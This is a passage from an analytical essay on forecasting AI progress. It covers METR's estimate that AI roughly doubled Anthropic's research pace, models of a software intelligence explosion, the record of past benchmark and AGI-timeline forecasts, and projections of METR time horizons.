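Premise (3) is false if it means that developers have no candidates for the next large gain. In 2026 they can enlarge pretraining, buy or generate better text, extend RL to more kinds of task, or try designs such as LeCun's. All the changes since 2019 came from methods that somebody had described at least a year before they produced gains.

The premise is much stronger if it means that developers do not know how much a method will help until they have tried it at full scale. One reason, according to Davidson (2026) in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, is that many improvements help little in small experiments and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, a design that uses only part of the network for each token saves 10% of the compute in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, but makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup>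 FLOP four times as efficient. A laboratory that tested it only at the small scale might reasonably drop it. A larger run can also help less than expected. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, perhaps because xAI had invested less in the accompanying methods.

In 2001, chipmakers could state the half-pitch and gate length they would need in 2010, but often did not know which technology would produce them. AI developers have roughly the opposite problem, because they have a list of technologies but cannot predict how much each will improve their models, except where a scaling law can be used to predict the loss.

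Developers also know more than they publish. OpenAI released its loss figures nine months after the curve had bent. Until then, outside forecasters could see its models improving but could not tell how much of the gain came from pretraining.

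## AI systems that help to build AI

Developers now use language models to write code, run experiments and analyse results while they build the next model. Better models could speed up this research, and faster research would produce better models sooner. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an essay on METR's study of Anthropic, reports one example. A researcher at the company told METR that staff once left some experiments undone because setting up a single idea could take two days, but that with AI help they now test many more. Most of the trends described so far come from years when developers had little help of this kind. If the help keeps growing, extending those trends will underestimate future progress.

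### The condition for lasting acceleration

Research tends to get harder as a field matures, because people find the easier ideas first. A better model therefore speeds up progress only if it adds more research output than the rising difficulty takes away.

Suppose a laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its training methods. The second doubling needs *d* times as much research work, and the better model multiplies the laboratory's research output by *m*. The second doubling then takes 12 × *d*/*m* months. Progress speeds up if *m* is larger than *d* and slows down if *m* is smaller. The table gives the months needed for each doubling in three cases.

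| Doubling | *d* = 1.5, output doubles every time | *d* = 2.5, output doubles every time | *d* = 1.5, output doubles only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Third | 6.8 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 23.4 | 20.3 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 29.3 | 30.4 |

In the first case each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula allows any number of doublings within 48 months. Something else, such as the time needed to train a model, would set a limit before then. In the second case AI doubles the laboratory's output at every step, but progress still slows. In the third, AI help arrives once and then stops improving, so progress speeds up briefly before slowing. The first and third cases are identical up to the second doubling, so one speed-up can't show which case a laboratory is in.

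Davidson expresses the condition as a single number, *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If inputs have to grow by 10% a year to keep efficiency growing by 15% a year, *r* is 1.5. He considers the case where AI has automated all research on AI software and the number of chips stays about the same. Each doubling of efficiency would then let the same chips do twice as much research, so *m* would be 2. Progress would speed up if *r* were above 1 and slow down if it were below. The first case in the table corresponds to an *r* of 1.7, and the second to 0.76.

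While AI only assists people, an *r* above 1 is not enough for progress to speed up on its own. If each doubling of efficiency raises research output by 20% instead of 100%, and the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, it takes 25% longer than the last. Laboratories can keep up their pace by adding staff and chips, as the chip industry did, but progress then comes from higher spending rather than from the feedback.

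### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether this feedback had begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

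METR's central estimate, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team reached this conclusion, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is the AECI scores of Anthropic's models. In the summary thezvi quotes, METR estimated that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

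That interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it assumed the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

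The estimate also depends on models that the public has never used. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Thezvi concedes that, with the public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise grew at its old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Brinsa writes more cautiously that they make a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. That caution seems right because the evidence comes from three models that one company trained within about four months.

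The scores that Kaplan published in December allow a rough check of METR's estimate. The AECI of Anthropic's models rose from 130 to 140.5 between June 2024 and February 2025, or about 16 points a year. It then rose to 186.3 by November 2026, or about 26 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. The second period includes eight months that METR counted as part of the slower era, so this result is consistent with METR's estimate. But the scores are Anthropic's own, and the first period is short.

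Outsiders can check little else, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages and redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

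### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and called this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied Anthropic's progress by about 1.7.

Other causes probably mattered more at first. METR thought they played a large part in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), published before METR's study, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that the company's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

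Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity rose much faster than the measured pace of progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) reports that the company's researchers gave a median estimate of twice their normal productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and an average of four times with Claude Mythos Preview. By October the average in informal polls was about 12 times, for the most capable internal model. Staff had voted by emoji on Slack, and METR treated the result as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Todd also cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. He concluded that AI assistance was real but probably too small to explain the jump in capability that came with Mythos.

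Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company might be only twice as fast overall. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. The work then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or 0.50, of the original time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the work would take 45% of the original time, making the company only 2.2 times as fast. On these numbers, helping people to write code even more quickly would add little. Further acceleration would require AI to take over other work, such as choosing better experiments so that researchers needed fewer of them.

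OpenAI reports a smaller contribution from AI. It ranks AI behind long-term research and compute as a cause of the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This does not contradict METR, because the two companies may differ and METR was explaining benchmark scores rather than pretraining loss. METR's 80% is also for October, when AI's share had already been growing for some time.

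### Anthropic's own estimate in August

In a public risk report that August, Anthropic had said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. According to ETV Bharat, METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

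The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either estimate, so the two parties disagreed mainly about how to describe the same evidence. The description matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for AI's contribution to research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

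### Whether the speed-up will continue

METR had not expected to find a large acceleration. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its report, diminishing returns to research and a dependence on growing compute meant that a marked speed-up would probably require a large increase in some other input. METR now attributes most of the speed-up to AI, which would be such an input. It also saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in its final view.

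Some readers extrapolated from these findings to predict complete automation. thezvi writes that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its successors without people, may be less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These forecasts assume that AI can take over the hardest tasks as quickly as it took over the easier ones. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

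If research does become fully automated, the outcome depends on *r*, and Davidson examines one reason companies may overestimate *r*. Many improvements help more in larger training runs, so part of the measured gain from new methods comes from the recent growth in training compute. Most of that part would disappear if AI began to improve software much faster than anyone could build chips.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the bonus, the company would test the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match that result, the real gain at constant compute is a factor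 of 2.5.

On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth rates, this correction lowers *r* by about a quarter. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, which leaves compute little time to grow between comparisons, so he concludes the effect is small. It could still change the outcome if *r* is near the threshold, since a measured value of 1.2 would become 0.9. Nobody outside the companies can tell how near it is, so Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle this.

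OpenAI's Pachocki expects that AI could speed up one part of research very suddenly. His company saw such a change with open mathematics problems, and he thinks a similar one is plausible in deep learning, where people have often missed simple ideas for years. He says many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession "as soon as 2027". If that happened, an *m* estimated from today's AI assistance would be far too low.

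Pachocki partly concedes a weakness in the comparison with mathematics when he writes that deep learning relies more on experiments. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a laboratory can test an idea about pretraining only by training models with it. Testing an idea that helps only at large scale takes a lot of computation, so an AI system that proposed a thousand good ideas of this kind would have to wait for chips to try them. Pachocki also doubts that work on controlling AI will advance fast enough to let AI development speed up as much as it could. If developers agree, they may deliberately hold back some of the gains.

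The chip industry also had a feedback loop, because engineers designed new chips with software that ran on older ones. Yet density doubled at a steady rate, and each doubling needed many times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Poor returns to research do not explain the lack of acceleration, since *r* would have been about 4.6 if research effort had grown 20-fold over 40 years while density doubled every two years. The feedback was weak because faster computers did only part of the work, so doubling chip density came nowhere near doubling designers' output. Anthropic was in a similar position in October 2026, when AI assisted researchers who still directed the work. But a language model might eventually do the rest of the work too, which chip-design software could not do.

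## How past AI forecasts turned out

Past forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly been too low, a few by a wide margin, while forecasts that AI would match people at nearly everything within a year or two have been too early. Very few forecasts made more than four years ahead have reached their target dates, so the record is a better guide to next year than to the 2030s.

### Extending a trend

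Ho and colleagues tested how well they could have extrapolated their own capability scores from the start of September 2024. They fitted a straight line to the leading models up to then and compared it with the models of the following year. The line was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived that same month. The small error is encouraging because they deliberately picked the worst date for their method. But they ran the test afterwards, on scores that draw partly on benchmarks from 2025.

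Their paper also contains a real forecast, from late 2025, that the best model would gain 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 scored 1.60 units and GPT-5 scored 2.65, compared with 125.8 and 150 on the public Epoch Capabilities Index. One unit is therefore about 23 index points, and the forecast is about 13 points a year. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that gives roughly 164 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. By this rough conversion, progress was about three months ahead of the forecast after 13 months. Extending the same trend, Ho and colleagues expect a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

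METR's trend line from March 2025 missed by much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. At the line's doubling time of 212 days, the best model of February 2026 should have reached about three hours, or four at the fast end of METR's confidence interval. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and even its lowest adjusted estimate for that model was a little over five. The line would not have reached 12 hours until the end of March 2027, nearly 14 months later. As Ho and colleagues note, METR had identified a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling about every four months. That rate would have given about eight hours, still too low but much closer.

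At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, found the arguments for very fast progress fairly convincing and thought a time horizon of eight hours by that summer was plausible. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, though he said the speed-up might have been a single jump with the release of o3. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

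Greenblatt then forecast a doubling every 170 days for the next two years or so. Starting from GPT-5's level, that pace implies a time horizon of about five hours by February 2026, less than half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. Models had reached an eight-hour horizon about six months after the date he had earlier thought plausible. Within a year he had been too optimistic about the pace and then too pessimistic, although he was following the data closely and each revision was reasonable when he made it.

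### Guessing benchmark scores

Some forecasters predict scores by judgement, weighing past trends against what they know about coming models. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned such forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. One question concerned MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt.

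The forecasters predicted a score of 57.1% on the Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) benchmark. The result was 68%, far out in the tail of the probability distribution they had given. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video-recognition test, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

Google published the 50.3% result on the day the MATH question closed, so the size of the miss was partly due to luck. Weak forecasters don't explain it, though. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the group gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3% even then. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. Anyone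 who had collected such cases would have given a jump on MATH more than a tiny probability.

The next year's forecasts were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed on MMLU again, with a median of 72.5%, even though Steinhardt thought that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

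*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) also checks Steinhardt's reasoning. He had listed several improvements that together might add 14 points on MATH, and most of them happened. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text, which also raises scores. He was predicting gains from methods that researchers had already described, whereas the 2021 forecasters had to allow for a model they had not seen. However, one participant in both Hypermind's contest and another tournament sat out the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

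The other tournament, held in 2022, included 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI exceeded expectations on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

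The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from a general habit of doubting new technology. Across the 38 resolved questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the extended trend either. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

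### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did much better in AI Digest's survey of 421 people about progress during 2025. The table uses the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column is the models' actual gain divided by the gain the median participant predicted, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / predicted gain |
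|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |

The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, which appeared while the survey was being prepared, and some participants worked from older, lower figures. Several participants who explained their Cybench forecasts thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. Participants expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because developers were known to optimise for it, but the score stalled at around 81%.

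These participants were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their forecasts were probably better because they followed the field and did not assume that progress would slow. But those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-run questions was not linked to beliefs about long-run dangers. Forecasting next year's benchmarks well is therefore little evidence that someone's view of the 2040s is right.

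Broader panels of experts were still underestimating AI progress at the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, five years earlier than predicted. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The 2026 forecast was in effect two correct answers, three fewer than GPT-5.2 gave.

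The panel made a similar mistake the following spring. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on 8 May, while some participants were still answering. METR's chart jumps when it adds a model, so a few weeks' growth can exceed several months of a smooth trend. The error in a forecast for a fixed date can therefore be large or small depending on whether a jump comes just before or just after that date.

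### A scenario graded by its authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and far surpass human ability by the end of 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that a detailed story is always less likely than a vague one.

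In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting how AI would develop up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises how much of it came true. Some of his errors were events that happened earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers went back to this post because it had turned out well. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of being right by luck, about five will look prophetic. A forecaster's next prediction is a fairer test, because readers have not picked it for its success.

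AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace in the first nine months, and reports that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure is an average over categories, which the group used because seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned compute and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, so the estimate depends on the method.

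The individual grades vary widely. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in the authors' own model, but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The grade for how much AI speeds up research was poor mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, they say that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

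At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the scenario's year of runaway progress would lengthen to run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects compute and research staff to grow more slowly than before, so it adjusts its estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030. This calculation assumes that a single multiplier applies to everything, which the grades do not support.

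Of two forecasts the scenario made for the end of 2026, one looks close and the other looks too fast. The scenario forecast that AI would speed up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9. METR's estimates for Anthropic in October 2026 imply about 1.7, though METR measured a slightly different quantity and was very unsure of AI's share. The group's model also forecast that the 80% time horizon would reach about three working weeks. Reaching that from just over three hours in May would require a doubling every six or seven weeks for the rest of the year, about twice as fast as the quickest pace METR has found for any long stretch.

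Bold predictions that fail are easier to forget than Kokotajlo's post, and *2025 in AI predictions* collects several. Elon Musk expected AI in 2025 to be "smarter than any single human". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have general AI by the end of the year. None of these predictions came true. The forecasters were not a random sample, since people who make confident public predictions tend to have extreme views, and a collector picks the predictions worth repeating.

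### Money, chips and public opinion

Forecasts about AI's effects have been both too low and too high. Participants in AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. They were too low partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from the previous August. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which from the correct figure gives at most $19 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. The participants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on such questions partly because they had less data to extrapolate.

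In late 2021 a blogger disputed claims that Moore's Law was finished, arguing that AI hardware still had a great deal of room to grow, and reviewed the forecast four years later. Total compute had grown enormously, and buyers were spending far more on it, as predicted. The forecast did worse on smaller transistors. The industry roadmap has postponed an 8-nanometre half-pitch from 2028 to 2033, and the memory cells built into processors have almost stopped shrinking. Designers more than made up for this by specialising their chips for neural networks. Ordinary memory chips, which the blogger thought had stopped improving, kept getting denser, by about a factor of two per decade.

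Chipmakers similarly passed the 45-nanometre node using a method their roadmap had left out. A forecaster could be right about the total but wrong about its source. A forecast of AI compute based on transistor density alone would have been far too low.

### Dates for human-level AI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match people in all areas, but the predicted dates have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Metaculus forecasts for two definitions of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025.

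Forecasters who use all their information should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expected to move a date earlier, they should move it now. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that the earlier dates were too late, or that different people joined the crowd. But not all revisions have gone the same way. Kokotajlo and Lifland's expected dates became later during 2025, as did Greenblatt's. In July 2026 the Metaculus forecast for the stricter of its two definitions was October 2032, a couple of years later than the review's rounded figure would imply. Each definition also counts different achievements, so part of any gap between sources comes from differences in what people are forecasting.

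Forecasts of narrower milestones could be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute runs ForecastBench, the main test of this, and its summer 2026 report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI had probably caught up. Cowen was much closer, at least on the questions in that test.

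Anthropic made a more ambitious forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance of this by early 2027 at around 6%. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished that it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps that people could check.

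## What forecasters can and cannot infer

Neither side's conclusion follows from its premises, because neither side specifies which quantity is being forecast or how far ahead. The sceptic concludes in (4) that nobody can forecast AI capability the way the chip industry forecast transistor density, while the other side concludes in (C) that forecasters can extrapolate the trends.

Forecasters may be able to predict total progress without knowing which methods will produce it. Chip density kept doubling through years when the roadmap had no known solution for many of its requirements. A trend line fitted to capability scores up to September 2024 was only slightly too low a year later, although reasoning models had arrived in the meantime. To get from (3) to (4), a sceptic would have to show that large gains come so irregularly that they push the total outside any useful margin of error. The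 pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024, so a useful margin has to allow for a change of that size.

A steady trend in an overall score doesn't show which abilities will come next. OpenAI found that, in the company's own research work, its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs and serves models. Forecasters could not have inferred the large gap between monitoring and launching runs from the average alone.

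### How far ahead each method works

Training compute is the easiest of the four quantities to forecast, because developers have to arrange chips, sites and power years before they use them, and a forecaster can add up what companies have already committed. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, counts such spending as real evidence, since the investors lose money if they are wrong. The method works for two or three years ahead. If a forecaster expects compute to grow fivefold a year and it grows 3.5-fold, the forecast is about twice the actual figure after two years and six times the actual figure after five. In the short run, the main error comes from how a company divides its chips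 between pretraining and other uses. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 even though its total supply was growing.

A developer can use small models to forecast loss precisely, but only for the run it is planning, usually a few months to a year ahead. The forecast fails mainly when the recipe or the training text changes. Outsiders can forecast much less because they see only the losses that companies choose to publish. After the bend in OpenAI's curve in early 2026, a line through its earlier figures would have been badly wrong within months.

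Few forecasters have predicted overall capability better than a straight line through recent scores. The main risk in extending that line is a change in the rate of progress. If progress on Epoch AI's index slowed from its recent 14 points a year to 6, the rate for models without reasoning training, a forecast that assumed 14 would be 8 points too high after one year (about seven months of progress at the old rate) and 24 points too high after three years. One to two years is a sensible limit for such forecasts.

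Nobody has a good way to forecast when a particular ability will appear before some model shows signs of it. Once models score clearly above guessing, a curve fitted to their scores is useful for a few months ahead, or for models with several times as much compute. Before that, forecasts are wrong mainly because the number and difficulty of the steps in the task are unknown. There may also be no test for the ability yet. In OpenAI's essay on its loss figures, Jakub Pachocki writes that the company may not yet be testing for the abilities he expects next.

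### From 16 hours to a working month

A forecast of METR's time horizon shows how these errors combine. The starting point is Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon METR published on 8 May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure. The target is 167 hours, METR's working month. The number of doublings between them is

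log<sub>2</sub>(167/16) = log<sub>2</sub>(10.4) = 3.38

At METR's three doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, the best model would take 301, 443 or 663 days to reach a one-month horizon, and would get there in March 2027, July 2027 or March 2028.

If the starting value were off by a factor of two, the forecast date would move by one doubling time, or 89 to 196 days, while the fastest and slowest doubling times give dates 362 days apart. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings away, and the three dates for reaching it span about two years.

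The capability index gives a partial check on METR's trend. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the rule comes from models METR had already measured, and both measures rely mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

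Each of the three dates assumes that a past rate continues. The table adds a case in which progress speeds up and one in which it slows down. In the fast case, a new method or AI-run research makes each doubling take 20% less time than the one before, starting from 89 days. In the slow case, money or chips run short and the index rises by only 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning training. By the five-point rule, the horizon then doubles every 304 days. The weights are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

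| Case | Illustrative weight | One-month horizon at 50% success | One-month horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from 89 days | 10% | December 2026 | March 2027 |
| 89 days per doubling | 20% | March 2027 | October 2027 |
| 131 days per doubling | 30% | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 196 days per doubling | 25% | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| Inputs slow, 304 days per doubling | 15% | March 2029 | February 2031 |

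The projected dates for 50% success span one year using only the three past rates, and more than two years when the two added cases are included. Under these weights, there is a 60% chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 and an 85% chance by the end of 2028.

The dates for 80% success are later because METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours, which is 5.75 doublings short of 167 hours. The chance of reaching the target by the end of 2027 falls from 60% to 30%, and the full range of dates widens to almost four years. Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would bring the three middle dates forward by 33 to 72 days. The calculation assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, but the gap between them has recently grown, so the 80% dates may be too early.

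Some evidence has arrived since May. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam was writing in November, about 196 days after METR's figure for Mythos Preview. For that date, the five cases imply horizons of 99, 74, 45, 32 and 25 hours. If Todd's estimate refers to 50% success, it falls between the 131-day and 196-day cases, and a forecaster who trusted it would give less weight to the two fastest cases. But Todd converted an index into hours without anyone having timed people on tasks for that purpose, so his estimate deserves less trust than a measurement.

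Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. If they are right, the acceleration would fade when spending growth slows, which is a reason to give the slow case more weight.

Even a correct forecast of METR's horizon may be a poor guide to whether models can do a month of real work. Naam calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The index would predict a horizon 33 times as long for OpenAI's models. Real-work horizons would need five doublings to reach that length, which would take another 1.8 years at 131 days each. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case it would take longer. Some of the most valuable research work is also harder to train for.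 According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, developers cannot easily use RL where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

### What two large reviews advise

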